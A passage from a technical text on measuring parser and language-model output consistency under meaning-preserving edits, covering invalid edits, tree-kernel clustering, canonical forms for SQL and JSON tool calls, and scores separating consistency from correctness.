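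Tran's results for word-level edits differ from those of Romanou and colleagues by 26 percentage points. The two sets of edits only partly overlap, and Tran's includes synonyms. The criteria for accepting an edit also differ. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the question keeps its answer and all the information needed to reach it, which allows some changes in wording that a judge of meaning might reject. Tran's sample was also much smaller, with 313 pairs across all kinds of edit, compared with 2,400 for word-level edits alone in *Brittlebench*.

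For a semantic parser, the tester should check that an edit leaves the correct query or tool call unchanged. Checking only the final answer is too lenient, because two different queries can return the same rows from one database. For example, if every council in the database was elected in 1872, removing the year from a question about councils elected in 1872 changes the correct query but not the answer.

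Judges need checking as well. Romanou and colleagues compared their model's verdicts with those of three experts on a smaller sample, and the verdicts matched 94% of the time. In a separate check of paraphrases, they included deliberately bad ones, about 5% of the sample, to see whether the human judges would mark them down. Tran tested the judge on edits that do change the content, such as added hidden instructions, and it classified only 15% of them as having the same meaning. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, since a high validity rate means little if the edits barely alter the text.

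A low overall rate of invalid edits can hide a higher rate for particular benchmarks or types of edit. Romanou and colleagues' model found five invalid edits among 2,400, all from two benchmarks and two types of edit. Each combination of benchmark and edit had 100 examples, so the five came from at most 400 pairs, where the failure rate was at least 1.25%, compared with 0.2% overall. Some of the invalid edits split phrases such as *greater than* or deleted words such as *of* from a quantitative relation, and such wording is common in database questions. Even if annotators find no invalid edits in a random sample of 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

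### When a changed parse is right

Replacing one plural noun with another can change the correct parse, even if the sentence stays grammatical. In *The mayor watched the crowd with binoculars*, the mayor probably has the binoculars, so *binoculars* should attach to *watched*. If *banners* replaces *binoculars*, the crowd probably has the banners, so *banners* should attach to *crowd*. If a consistency test used this edit, a parser would fail for correctly changing the attachment and pass for leaving it unchanged.

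Changing even a year can change the correct parse. In *My grandmother described the fire in 1950*, the year could date the description or the fire. If the year is changed to 1505, it can plausibly date only the fire, so it should attach to *fire*. Kalpakchi and Boye drew numbers from 1100 to 2100, a range wide enough to cause such changes in ambiguous sentences.

Testers can deal with ambiguity in several ways. They can leave out sentences in which the edited phrase could attach to more than one word, although this removes some of the sentences that parsers find hardest. They can choose replacements that keep the same readings plausible, such as years from 1940 to 1980 for the grandmother. They can also have annotators record every acceptable tree for each version, and count a change as a fault only if the new tree is not among them, but then a parser that switches between two acceptable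 readings for no reason will pass.

Quantities cause a different problem, because changing the number can change the correct parse in some languages. Kalpakchi and Boye acknowledge that some of their four-digit numbers were not years, but argue that a consistent parser should handle amounts of money or temperatures equally well. That is reasonable for English, where *1872 pounds* and *1505 pounds* have the same structure, but not always for Russian, one of the four languages they tested. According to the Universal Dependencies page *nummod*, the Russian word for *one* agrees with its noun and takes the label nummod. When the counted phrase is the subject, larger numbers put the noun in the genitive case and take the label nummod:gov.

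In Russian, the last word of a longer number usually determines the form of the noun after it, so *1871 roubles* and *1872 roubles* need different noun endings and different labels. Kalpakchi and Boye's numbers include 1361, 1461, 1721 and 1731, which all end in the word for *one*. Replacing 1872 with one of these before a noun leaves the noun with the wrong ending, and no label is clearly correct. Years usually avoid the problem, because the Russian word for *year* in a phrase such as *in the year 1872* does not change with the number.

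The construction is common enough to matter. Universal Dependencies counts 3,573 uses of nummod:gov in SynTagRus, the Russian treebank Kalpakchi and Boye used, though most of these will involve numbers without four digits. Because they did not separate years from quantities, some of the inconsistency they measured in Russian may be legitimate. A tester with gold parses could exclude most quantities by skipping numerals labelled nummod or nummod:gov, although this would also exclude some years in treebanks that label dates inconsistently.

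### How invalid edits inflate the result

Let c be the share of valid edits that wrongly change the parser's output, v the share of edits that are invalid, and q the share of invalid edits that change the output. The measured rate of inconsistency is

m = (1 − v)c + vq

Suppose a parser changes its output on 5% of valid edits and 80% of invalid ones. The table shows the effect of different shares of invalid edits. Its first and last rows use the failure rates that Romanou et al. and Tran found for word-level edits.

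| Invalid edits | Measured inconsistency | Share of changes that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5.15% | 3% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 26% | 24.5% | 85% |

Invalid edits distort the measured inconsistency rate more for better parsers. If the true rate is 1% and 2% of edits are invalid, the measured rate is about 2.6%.

Invalid edits cause more trouble when one changed output is enough to make a whole batch count as inconsistent. Suppose a parser never changes its output on a valid edit, each batch contains 50 edits, and 2% of edits are invalid. If 80% of invalid edits change the output, each edit has a 1.6% chance of producing a false alarm. If these false alarms are independent, about 55% of batches (1 − 0.984⁵⁰) will look inconsistent. If only 0.2% of edits are invalid, about 8% of batches still will. In practice, invalid edits tend to cluster in ambiguous sentences,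 so they would affect fewer batches, but those batches could contain many false alarms.

To correct the measured rate, a tester can have annotators inspect a random sample of the changed outputs. In the 10% row, about 36% of the changes would be real inconsistencies. Multiplying the measured rate of 12.5% by 0.36 gives 4.5%, and dividing that by the 90% of edits that are valid gives the true rate of 5%. The division requires estimating v from a separate sample of all edits, but it makes little difference when v is small.

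Safarzadeh and colleagues propose a rougher adjustment, which turns the measured accuracy into a range based on the judges' average doubt about the paraphrases. If accuracy is 60% and average confidence is 0.9, the figure is widened by 10% of its value each way, giving a range of 54% to 66%. This conveys the uncertainty but does not show which paraphrases are bad, and a tester needs to know that before blaming the parser for a particular change in output.

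## Deciding when two outputs, or two errors, count as the same

The consistency equation requires two outputs to be equal, so the tester has to define "equal" before running the test. The simplest method is to remove from each output whatever the edits were allowed to change. For year swaps, this means blanking out the numeral. What remains is the output's canonical form. Two outputs count as the same if their canonical forms match, and two wrong outputs with the same canonical form count as the same kind of error.

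### The strict rule

Under Kalpakchi and Boye's strict standard, two trees belong to the same error cluster only if all heads, relations, tags and features match. The table shows three invented parses of *In 1872 the town elected a new council* after a year swap. Each tree matches the gold parse except in the details listed.

| Tree | Year | Where the year hangs | Relation | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
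| A | 1654 | *town* | nummod | NUM |
| B | 1505 | *town* | nummod | NOUN, with the feature Number=Sing |
| C | 1731 | *council* | nummod | NUM |

Under the strict rule, these are three different kinds of error. A and B attach every word the same way but tag the year differently. If the parser returned tree A again for 1698, that tree would join the first cluster. Correct trees also match each other, so one cluster in a batch may contain no errors.

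The strict rule is slightly looser than the equation, because Kalpakchi and Boye ignore the dictionary forms of all words, not just the numeral's. If a parser gave *elect* as the dictionary form of *elected* in one version and *elected* in another, the two trees would still match.

### Computing similarity with a tree kernel

Kalpakchi and Boye checked whether trees matched by computing a similarity score for every pair in a batch. The computation has four steps.

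**Rewriting the tree.** The score they used cannot handle labels on the links between words, so the labels must become nodes. Croce, Moschitti and Basili (2011), in *Structured Lexical Similarity via Convolution Kernels on Dependency Trees*, proposed several ways to do this. In their grammatical relation centred tree, each word becomes a node named after its relation. Under it are a node for the word's tag and the relation nodes of its dependents. The word itself normally hangs below the tag, but Kalpakchi and Boye put its features there instead, since the years differ by design. Tree A then looks like this, with shortened features:

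```
(root
  (nsubj
    (nummod (case (ADP)) (NUM (Digit,Card)))
    (det (DET (Def,Art)))
    (NOUN (Sing)))
  (VERB (Ind,Past,Fin))
  (obj
    (det (DET (Ind,Art)))
    (amod (ADJ (Pos)))
    (NOUN (Sing))))
```

**Counting shared fragments.** A convolution partial tree kernel counts the fragments that two trees have in common. A fragment is a node with any selection of its children, any selection of their children, and so on. Moschitti, in *Efficient Convolution Kernels for Dependency and Constituent Syntactic Trees*, defines the kernel as a sum over all pairs of nodes, one from each tree:

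K(T₁, T₂) = Σ Δ(n₁, n₂)

Here Δ is the number of shared fragments that start at both nodes. It is 0 if the nodes have different labels. Otherwise it is 1, for the node alone, plus a contribution from every sequence of children that the two nodes share. If no label repeats among the children and the shared children come in the same order under both nodes, Δ is the product of (1 + Δ) over the shared children.

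Comparing tree A with itself shows how the numbers grow. The nummod node has two children, and each can be absent, present alone, or present with its own child, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 fragments. The count is (1 + 9)(1 + 3)(1 + 2) = 120 for nsubj, 48 for obj, and (1 + 120)(1 + 2)(1 + 48) = 17,787 for the root. Adding all other pairs of matching nodes gives K(A, A) = 18,009.

If tree B replaces the second copy, the year's tag no longer matches. The count for nummod falls from 9 to 3, which reduces nsubj to 48 and the root to 7,203. The total is K(A, B) = 7,350.

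Large trees share more fragments than small ones, so the raw count is hard to interpret. Dividing it by √(K(T₁, T₁) × K(T₂, T₂)) normalises it to a score between 0 and 1. For A and B, the score is 7,350 / √(18,009 × 18,021), or about 0.41.

Kalpakchi and Boye then built a graph for each batch, with one point per tree and a line between any two trees that scored exactly 1. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other, and it is maximal if no other point is joined to all of its points. They used a standard method, the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, to find the maximal cliques and treated each one as a cluster.

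They chose the kernel because they wanted errors near the root to lower the score more, and it does this. Changing the label of *town* in tree A from nsubj to nsubj:pass gives a score of 0.01 against the original tree, while changing *new* from amod to compound gives 0.27. An attachment score would count one mistake in each case.

The same property makes low scores hard to interpret. *Learning Structural Kernels for Natural Language Processing* (2015) notes that a related kernel, without a decay factor, gives extremely large values for equal trees, and that these values fall rapidly with small differences. A decay factor gives large fragments less weight. Moschitti uses two, one for the height of a fragment and one for the length of its child sequences, including gaps. The best values in his classification experiments were 0.4 and 0.8. In UDon2, the library Kalpakchi and Boye used, both default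 to 1, which means no decay (UDon2's *Advanced topics*).

The average scores between clusters were 0.12 or less for the off-the-shelf parsers. Kalpakchi and Boye took these low scores as a sign of many errors or of errors near the root. That doesn't follow if they kept the default settings, because moving the year from *town* to *council* is enough to lower the score to 0.11.

### Why the threshold matters

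A normalised score of exactly 1 means that the two rewritten trees are identical. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two trees' lists of fragment counts, so it reaches 1 only if one list is a multiple of the other. Because each tree is a fragment of itself, each must then appear whole inside the other, which is possible only if they are the same tree.

Identity is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. At a threshold of 1, the graph therefore splits into equivalence classes, with every tree joined to all the others in its class and to none outside it. Each tree belongs to exactly one cluster, and the clique algorithm can find the clusters easily.

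A tester who needs only the clusters can skip the kernel and instead write each tree as text, blank out the words and dictionary forms, and group identical texts. This takes one pass through 50 trees instead of 1,225 pairwise comparisons. It also avoids possible rounding errors, such as getting 0.9999999 instead of 1 when dividing a number by the product of two square roots.

When the threshold is below 1, similarity is not transitive. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and tree D is tree A with *new* labelled compound. A and B count as the same (0.41), and so do A and D (0.27), but B and D do not (0.11). The maximal cliques are {A, B} and {A, D}, so A belongs to two clusters, and the cluster sizes add up to four although there are only three trees. Merging all trees that are linked, directly or through other trees, would avoid the overlap, but it would put B and D in one cluster despite their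 low score.

Scores below 1 are more useful when there is no need to sort trees into groups. For example, *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021) uses the normalised kernel to measure how closely the wrong options in a multiple-choice question match the right one grammatically.

### Whether dropping the words can hide a difference

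Two different parses might produce the same rewritten tree once the words are removed, depending on where the tag node is. In Croce and colleagues' example, a word's tag appears among its dependents in sentence order. In *the town council*, the tag of *council* would come after the nodes for *the* and *town*.

With that layout, two different parses cannot look the same if neither has crossing links. The tag nodes, read from left to right, are in the same order as the words, so the tester can match each tag to its word and recover every head.

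This argument fails when links cross. In the phrase *large old town council*, one parse might attach *old* to *town* and *large* to *council*, while another attaches *large* to *town* and *old* to *council*, so its links cross. Both adjectives have the same tag, relation and feature, and both come before the two nouns, so the rewritten trees are identical.

If a program always puts the tag first in a node, it can treat two different parses of even a simple sentence as the same. In *The town council elected a new mayor*, one parse might make *council* the subject, with *town* as a compound modifier. Another might make *town* the subject, with *council* as its modifier. Both nouns are singular, so in both parses the subject node contains a noun tag, a determiner and a compound noun, in that order.

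Such collisions would make a parser look more consistent than it is. Blanking out only the edited word avoids them, as does comparing the head numbers directly. Direct comparison works in a year-swap batch because every word keeps its position.

### Other comparisons of the same three trees

The table applies several other rules to trees A, B and C.

| Comparison | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
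| Strict rule | Different | Different | Different |
| Normalised kernel, no decay | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Words with the same head and relation | 8/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Tree edit distance | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Output of the date collector | Same | Same | Same |
| Output of the repaired date collector | Different | Different | Same |

**Agreement in attachments** is the labelled attachment score computed with one of the parser's own trees in place of the gold parse. It is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores tags and features, so it scores A and B as identical.

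**Tree edit distance** is the smallest number of steps that turns one tree into the other, where each step inserts, deletes or renames a node. When a node is deleted, its children move up to its parent. The distances in the table treat each word as a node labelled with its relation and tag. A becomes B with one renaming. A becomes C in four steps, by deleting the year and its preposition under *town* and inserting both under *council*. The parser made only one wrong attachment, but it takes four steps because the preposition moved along with the year. Moving a longer phrase can increase the distance for the same mistake.

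*Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the distance into a similarity score by dividing it by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracting the result from 1. The score is 0.875 for A and B, and 0.5 for A and C.

Measures can disagree about which errors are serious. Dyomkin, in *The Dirty Little Secret of Constituency Parser Evaluation*, compared several on phrase-structure trees, which group words into nested phrases. One measure counts the edits needed to repair a tree. In one example, the parser attached *in 1986* to the wrong phrase, and the repair took five edits. In another, it gave a question the wrong label near the top of the tree, and the repair took one. A different measure, which compares the path from the root to each word, scored the second tree lower, at 84.9 out of 100 against 94.9 for the first, because the wrong label lies on the path to every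 word. Dyomkin considers that kind of error minor and so rejects the path measure, which shows that the choice of measure depends on the purpose of the test.

**Sameness for a later program** depends only on what that program reads. The date collector described earlier searches for a numeral that depends on the verb as obl. It finds none in A, B or C and records nothing, so the parser is consistent by this rule.

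The developer might then repair the program by adding a rule that looks for a numeral under the subject. The new version finds the year in tree A but misses it in B, where it is tagged NOUN, and in C, where it is attached to the object. The parser now counts as inconsistent, although its trees are the same ones that counted as consistent under the old program. Matching empty results are weak evidence that two trees are the same, because a program can fail to find something for many reasons.

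Testers can write such rules with existing tools. *UDon2* (Kalpakchi and Boye, 2020) describes functions that select words by tag, feature or chain of relations, and a function that finds nodes identical to a given node except in properties the user names.

### Types of error

A coarser rule groups errors by type. Dyomkin lists eleven examples, most of them wrong attachments of various kinds of phrase. The others include wrong labels and badly parsed noun clusters. In the first example, *He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986*, the parser attached the date to the company, *Applied*, instead of to *named*. If a second parser attached it to *officer*, the rule would put both errors in the same group, as wrong prepositional attachments, even though the trees would differ.

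Among the invented parses, A and C both attach the phrase *In* plus a year wrongly, so they share a type. B has that error and a wrong tag.

Types help show what a parser is bad at. A developer who learns that most of the instability comes from prepositional phrases knows which training examples to look for. But types can make a parser look more consistent than it is for a program that reads its trees. For example, the rule that recovers the year from under the subject works for A but fails for C.

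Error types also require a gold parse, because an attachment can't be identified as wrong without knowing the right one, whereas the strict rule can cluster a batch without a gold parse.

### Queries

Two database queries can look different and do the same thing. The strictest useful comparison ignores only differences in notation. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) converts each query to an abstract syntax tree, which represents its operations and their arguments. It renames table aliases in order of appearance, sorts conditions joined by AND, and turns the tree back into text. It then standardizes spacing and capitalization and removes closing semicolons and simple column aliases. Two queries have the same structure if the resulting texts match.

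For example, these two queries differ in the alias and in the order of the conditions:

```
SELECT e.town FROM elections AS e
WHERE e.body = 'council' AND e.year = 1872

SELECT x.town FROM elections AS x
WHERE x.year = 1872 AND x.body = 'council'
```

Both have the canonical form

```
select t1.town from elections as t1
where t1.body = 'council' and t1.year = 1872
```

A canonical form removes only the differences its designer thought of. None of the listed steps adds an alias, so the same query written without one would still count as different. So would a query with *year > 1871 AND year < 1873*, even if the database stores years as whole numbers, which makes the condition equivalent to *year = 1872*.

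Canonical forms can also make different outputs count as the same. Converting the whole query to lower case is harmless for commands such as SELECT, but it also changes text in quotation marks. Searches for the town *Reading* and for *reading* would get the same form, although SQLite, the database system in Zhou and colleagues' tests, normally treats them as different values.

The usual alternative is to run both queries and compare the results. This merges queries that differ only in construction, but it can also merge queries with different meanings. For the question *Which town held the earliest election?*, a model might write either of these:

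```
SELECT town FROM elections ORDER BY year LIMIT 1

SELECT town FROM elections
WHERE year = (SELECT MIN(year) FROM elections)
```

The first query sorts the elections and returns one row. The second returns every election held in the earliest year. The result depends on the data:

| Elections in the database | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Ashford 1835, Burton 1872 | Ashford | Ashford |
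| Ashford 1835, Burton 1835 | One of the two towns | Both towns |

Zhou and colleagues found such a pair for a question about the car with the lowest horsepower. Missing values can also make the two queries return different results, because SQLite puts rows without a year first when it sorts, but MIN ignores them.

Their other example counts the singers from each country. One query used COUNT(\*), which counts rows, and the other used COUNT(Singer_ID), which counts rows where the identifier is not missing. If the database requires every singer to have an identifier, the two queries mean the same thing and always return the same counts, but their canonical forms differ.

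Running both queries on several databases catches many coincidental matches, especially if the data include ties, missing values and duplicate rows. But it cannot prove that two queries always agree, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of SQL queries.

When a test swaps the year, comparing the two queries' results directly would be meaningless, because queries about 1872 and 1654 should return different rows. The tester should first put the same year into both queries, choosing a year for which the database has data. If the database has no elections from 1654, a correct query for that year and one that omits the condition on councils both return an empty table.

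### Tool calls and other JSON

Language models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format for nested fields and lists. Field order in a JSON object has no meaning, so a canonical form can list the fields in sorted order. It can also include default values, so that a call omitting an optional argument matches one that gives the default. Whether the number 1872 matches the text "1872" depends on the tool, since some tools accept both and others reject the text.

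After these steps, exact comparison works well for short calls but is less helpful for long records, where one misspelled name makes the whole output count as different. Several scores therefore give partial credit.

Zhao and colleagues break each output into values and record each value's position. Their score is the number of value-position pairs that the two outputs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the correct call is the newspaper search for the council election of 1872, which has three values: the tool's name, the topic and the year. The table shows how three faulty versions score against it.

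| Fault | Shared | In either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is missing | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| The year is outside the arguments | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The call names a different tool | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The first two faults probably have the same effect, since the search tool receives no year in either case, but their scores differ. The third could do far more harm than the second if the other tool deletes records, but their scores are equal.

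A schema-aware score lets the tester correct for this. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) presents a program that reads its instructions from the output's JSON Schema. The tester can set a weight and a comparison method for each field, and state whether order matters in each list. The program finds the best one-to-one pairing of items in unordered lists, and aligns ordered lists as sequences, allowing for insertions and deletions.

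Drchal's program also handles arbitrary identifiers. A model might number the steps of a plan 1 to 3 in one output and 91 to 93 in the next, then use those numbers to refer to the steps in later fields. Most scores treat every number as a mismatch. The program works out which identifiers correspond, then checks whether the references agree. Finding the exact correspondence can be very slow for large records, so the program uses an approximation.

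In Drchal's main example, two descriptions of a small organisation give the staff different numbers and list them in a different order, which doesn't lower the score. One description also leaves out an intern, swaps two agenda items, drops a letter from a third and gets a year wrong by one. The overall score is 0.77. That is a reasonable summary of how much of the record survived, but it doesn't show whether the part that mattered was lost. The example also gives partial credit for a nearly correct year, which would be a mistake in a search for events in 1872.

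Similarity scores need a baseline too. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) used a score based on tree edit distance to compare programs that language models wrote before and after changes to the request. They measured consistency separately from correctness, and point out that programs with different structures can behave identically. On their own set of open-ended tasks, programs written for the same unaltered request had an average similarity of only about 0.7, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. A score of 0.7 after an edit would therefore not show that the edit had any effect.

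They also tried a general measure of text similarity. All 26,532 comparisons scored above 0.91, so a threshold of 0.9 would have counted every pair of programs as the same.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule can change the result more than the choice of parser, as the Stanford parser's two scores in Kakkonen's robustness test showed. Testers should therefore choose the rule before they see the outputs.

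A tester can also apply several rules from strictest to loosest, ignoring first features, then tags, then relation labels, and counting the clusters each time. Each step can merge clusters but never split them, so the step at which the count drops shows which kind of information is unstable. For trees A, B and C, the count falls from three to two when the tester ignores both tags and features, because A and B then match. C stays separate until the tester ignores heads as well.

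| Use | Suitable rule | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a parser for unknown users | Strict equality of trees | Whether one rarely used feature causes most mismatches |
| Running one known program on the trees | Equality of that program's output | Whether the program found anything at all |
| Measuring how far apart two clusters are | Tree edit distance, or a kernel with decay | Sample pairs at several scores |
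| Looking for the cause of errors | Error types | Whether errors of one type need different repairs |
| Answering questions from a database | Equal results on several databases | Ties, missing values and empty results |
| Studying how a model builds its queries | Canonical syntax trees | Whether queries with different forms are equivalent |
| Making tool calls | Exact equality of canonical JSON | Default values and types that the tool accepts |
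| Extracting long records | A schema-aware score | Exact equality of the fields that matter most |

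## Scoring consistency separately from correctness

A tester who has a gold parse for each sentence can sort every pair of outputs into five cases. Most published scores add some of these cases together, so a reader can't tell how the total divides among them. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Parser Robustness* (Bigert, Sjöbergh and colleagues, 2005) defined the cases to work out how much accuracy parsers lose on misspelled text.

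### The five cases

Each result has a three-letter code, in which the first letter stands for the gold parse, the second for the parser's output on the original sentence, and the third for its output on the edited sentence. Two letters are the same if the parses they stand for are the same, apart from the change the edit should cause. The last two columns show where a parser might attach the year in *In 1872 the town elected a new council* before and after a year swap.

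| Case | Result | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | Right both times | *elected* | *elected* |
| aab | Right, then wrong | *elected* | *town* |
| aba | Wrong, then right | *town* | *elected* |
| abb | The same mistake twice | *town* | *town* |
| abc | Two different mistakes | *town* | *council* |

Bigert and colleagues sorted individual words into these cases because the systems they tested produced one line of output per word. The cases also work for whole sentences if the tester counts a parse with any mistake as wrong.

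If each code also stands for the share of results in that case, then

accuracy before the edit = aaa + aab

accuracy after the edit = aaa + aba

agreement = aaa + abb

A tester can measure how often the parses of the original and changed sentences agree without gold parses, but needs gold parses to measure the parser's accuracy on either set. When developers compare two versions of a model instead of two versions of a sentence, they call the share of cases that go from correct to incorrect the negative flip rate.

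A second account of the work by the same four authors, *Automatic Evaluation of Parser Robustness*, gives the measured shares for GTA, a rule-based Swedish parser that groups words into phrases:

| Case | 5% of words misspelled | 10% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| aab | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| aba | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| abb | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| abc | 0.8% | 1.4% |

GTA was wrong on about 11% of words in the clean text. It repeated 90% of those mistakes unchanged when 5% of the words were misspelled, and 82% when 10% were. These figures may overstate how stable its errors are, because most words were spelled correctly in both versions and many were probably too far from a misspelling to be affected.

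### Estimating lost accuracy without gold parses

Let D be the share of parses that change after the edit, and L the accuracy lost:

D = aab + aba + abc

L = aab − aba

Subtracting the second from the first gives D − L = 2aba + abc, which cannot be negative. The drop in accuracy, L, therefore cannot exceed D, the share of parses that change.

Bigert and colleagues also propose half of D as a lower bound. The difference between the loss and this bound is

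L − D/2 = (aab − 3aba − abc)/2

so the lower bound holds only if aab ≥ 3aba + abc. The parser must break right parses at least three times as often as it repairs wrong ones, with some margin for mistakes that turn into other mistakes.

They argue that a parser meets this condition if its accuracy p is at least two-thirds, given two assumptions. The first is that right parses are as common among the parses that change as among all parses, so aab = pD and aba + abc = (1 − p)D. The second is that when a wrong parse changes, it becomes another wrong parse at least as often as it becomes right, so aba ≤ abc. Then 3aba + abc is at most 2(aba + abc), which equals 2(1 − p)D. The condition therefore holds if p ≥ 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

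The first assumption was only roughly true for GTA. Its accuracy was 89%, but with 5% of words misspelled, only 79% of the parses that changed had been right before the misspellings were added. GTA still met the condition easily, because aab was 4.0% and 3aba + abc was 1.7%.

For the main experiment, Bigert and colleagues took 100,000 words of proofread Swedish and misspelled 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of them, repeating each level ten times. They expressed the loss as a share of the parser's original accuracy, p, which puts it between D/2p and D/p. Their best estimate is the midpoint, 3D/4p. Developers usually know p from earlier tests, and the calculation requires no other outside information. The table gives the results with 10% of words misspelled.

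| Parser | Accuracy on clean text | Parses that changed | Estimated share of accuracy lost | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earley | 90% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% to 9.1% |
| MCD | 82% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.2% to 10% |
| GTA | 89% | 11% | 9.4% | 6.2% to 12% |
| Malt | 79% | 17% | 16% | 11% to 22% |
| FDG | 90% | 19% | 16% | 11% to 21% |

Bigert and colleagues checked the method against small amounts of gold data for three of the parsers, between 4,000 and 14,000 words each. The real loss fell within the bounds for all three parsers at every level. With 10% of words misspelled, GTA lost 8.1% of its accuracy on this smaller text, against an estimate of 8.3%, and MCD lost 6.6%, against an estimate of 7.6%. The estimates for Malt were too high at every level; at 10%, the estimate was 16% and the real loss was 12%.

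The parsers' ranking is less informative than the bounds. MCD and Malt use the same parsing algorithm, but Malt also labels each relation, so more of its output can change. Bigert and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such parsers is not entirely fair.

### Two parsers with the same accuracy

Suppose parsers A and B each process 100 sentences before and after a year swap, and each gets 80 right both before and after.

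| Case | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 80 | 65 |
| aab | 0 | 15 |
| aba | 0 | 15 |
| abb | 20 | 2 |
| abc | 0 | 3 |

A returns the same tree for both versions of every sentence, so its agreement is 100%. B does so for only 67 sentences.

The lower bound on lost accuracy is wrong for B. B changed 33 parses, so the bound implies a loss of at least 16.5 percentage points, and the midpoint estimate is about 25 points. But B lost no accuracy, because it broke 15 right parses and repaired 15 wrong ones. It would have had to break at least 48 right parses to meet the condition. Both assumptions behind the condition also fail. Only 45% of the changed parses had been right, far below B's accuracy of 80%, and B's changed mistakes became right five times as often as they became different mistakes.

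A tester should expect year swaps to produce results like B's. A misspelling makes a sentence harder, so it mostly turns right parses into wrong ones, but a year swap is no more likely to do that than the reverse. If the tester had started with 1654 and swapped in 1872, every aab would have been an aba. When both years are drawn at random in the same way, aab and aba are equal on average, so aab can reach 3aba + abc only if all three are zero. The lower bound is therefore useless for neutral edits unless the parser is perfectly consistent. The upper bound still holds, but for B it shows only that accuracy fell by no more than 33 points.

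The table applies the common scores to both parsers.

| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the edit | aaa + aba | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement | aaa + abb | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the edit, given a right original | aaa / (aaa + aab) | 100% | 81% |
| Share of sentences right in both versions | aaa | 80% | 65% |
| Average of the worse score in each pair | aaa | 80% | 65% |
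| Share of original errors that are stable | abb / (aba + abb + abc) | 100% | 10% |
| Error consistency | Cohen's kappa on right and wrong | 1 | 0.06 |

Comparing accuracy before and after the edit misses all of B's inconsistency, because the losses and gains cancel out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a score with this weakness. They tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, and measured prompt robustness as the success rate on reworded instructions divided by the rate on the original instructions, capped at 1. A and B would both score 1. The measure detects one-sided losses, and Rabanser and colleagues found large differences between models, but it understates the sensitivity of any model that loses some tasks and gains others when the instructions are reworded.

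Accuracy given a right original leaves out every sentence whose original version the parser got wrong. If B had repeated all 20 of its original mistakes exactly, its agreement would have risen from 67% to 85%, but its accuracy given a right original would still be 81%. This score suits a user who only wants to know how often an irrelevant change makes a correct parse wrong.

The share of sentences parsed correctly in both versions mixes consistency with correctness. Parser A scores 80% although it is perfectly consistent. Another parser could get the same score by parsing all 100 originals correctly but only 80 of the changed versions.

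The worse score in each pair adds no information when parses are scored only as right or wrong. With a graded score such as labeled attachment score (LAS), it shows how bad the output can get, but it doesn't detect when an edit changes one mistake into another. The worst score also tends to fall as the tester adds edits, because each new version can lower the minimum but never raise it.

The share of stable errors is the most useful of these scores for writing corrections to a parser's mistakes, but it depends heavily on the denominator. B made the same mistake on both versions of two sentences. That is 10% of the 20 originals it got wrong, 40% of the five sentences it got wrong both times, and 6% of the 35 it got wrong at least once. The score also ignores the number of errors, so a parser that makes only one mistake and repeats it scores 100%.

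### Error consistency

Two systems that are each right 80% of the time will often be right on the same items by chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures more often than chance predicts. Their measure, error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, to a record of which answers were right. In a consistency test, the two raters are the parser on the original inputs and the parser on the edited inputs.

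The observed overlap is the share of sentences on which both outputs are right or both are wrong:

c_obs = aaa + abb + abc

If the parser is right with probability p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, and the two results are independent, the expected overlap is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the observed overlap beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

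For both parsers, the expected overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A's observed overlap is 1, so its kappa is 1. B's observed overlap is 0.70, so its kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a simple interpretation when the two accuracies are equal. If the second rater copies the first rater's result on some share of the items and otherwise produces one at random, with the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. For B, knowing whether the original parse was right therefore barely helps predict whether the edited one will be.

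Kappa treats abb and abc alike. If A had replaced each of its 20 mistakes with a different mistake after the edit, its agreement would have fallen to 80%, but its kappa would still be 1. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues criticised error consistency for this reason in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024). In their example, one system mistakes bears for cats and another mistakes bears for books, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. Their remedy, misclassification agreement, is kappa computed on the answers themselves, using only the items that both systems got wrong.

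Chance correction causes problems when a tester applies misclassification agreement to parsers. Suppose a parser gets 20 sentences wrong in both versions, always attaching the year to either the subject or the object. If it chooses the subject 90% of the time in each version, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the two attachments match in 18 of the 20 sentences, the score is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. If the parser chose the subject every time, the expected agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Yet an error that always takes the same form is the easiest to correct, so the plain share of repeated mistakes, here 18 out of 20, is a better guide for correcting errors.

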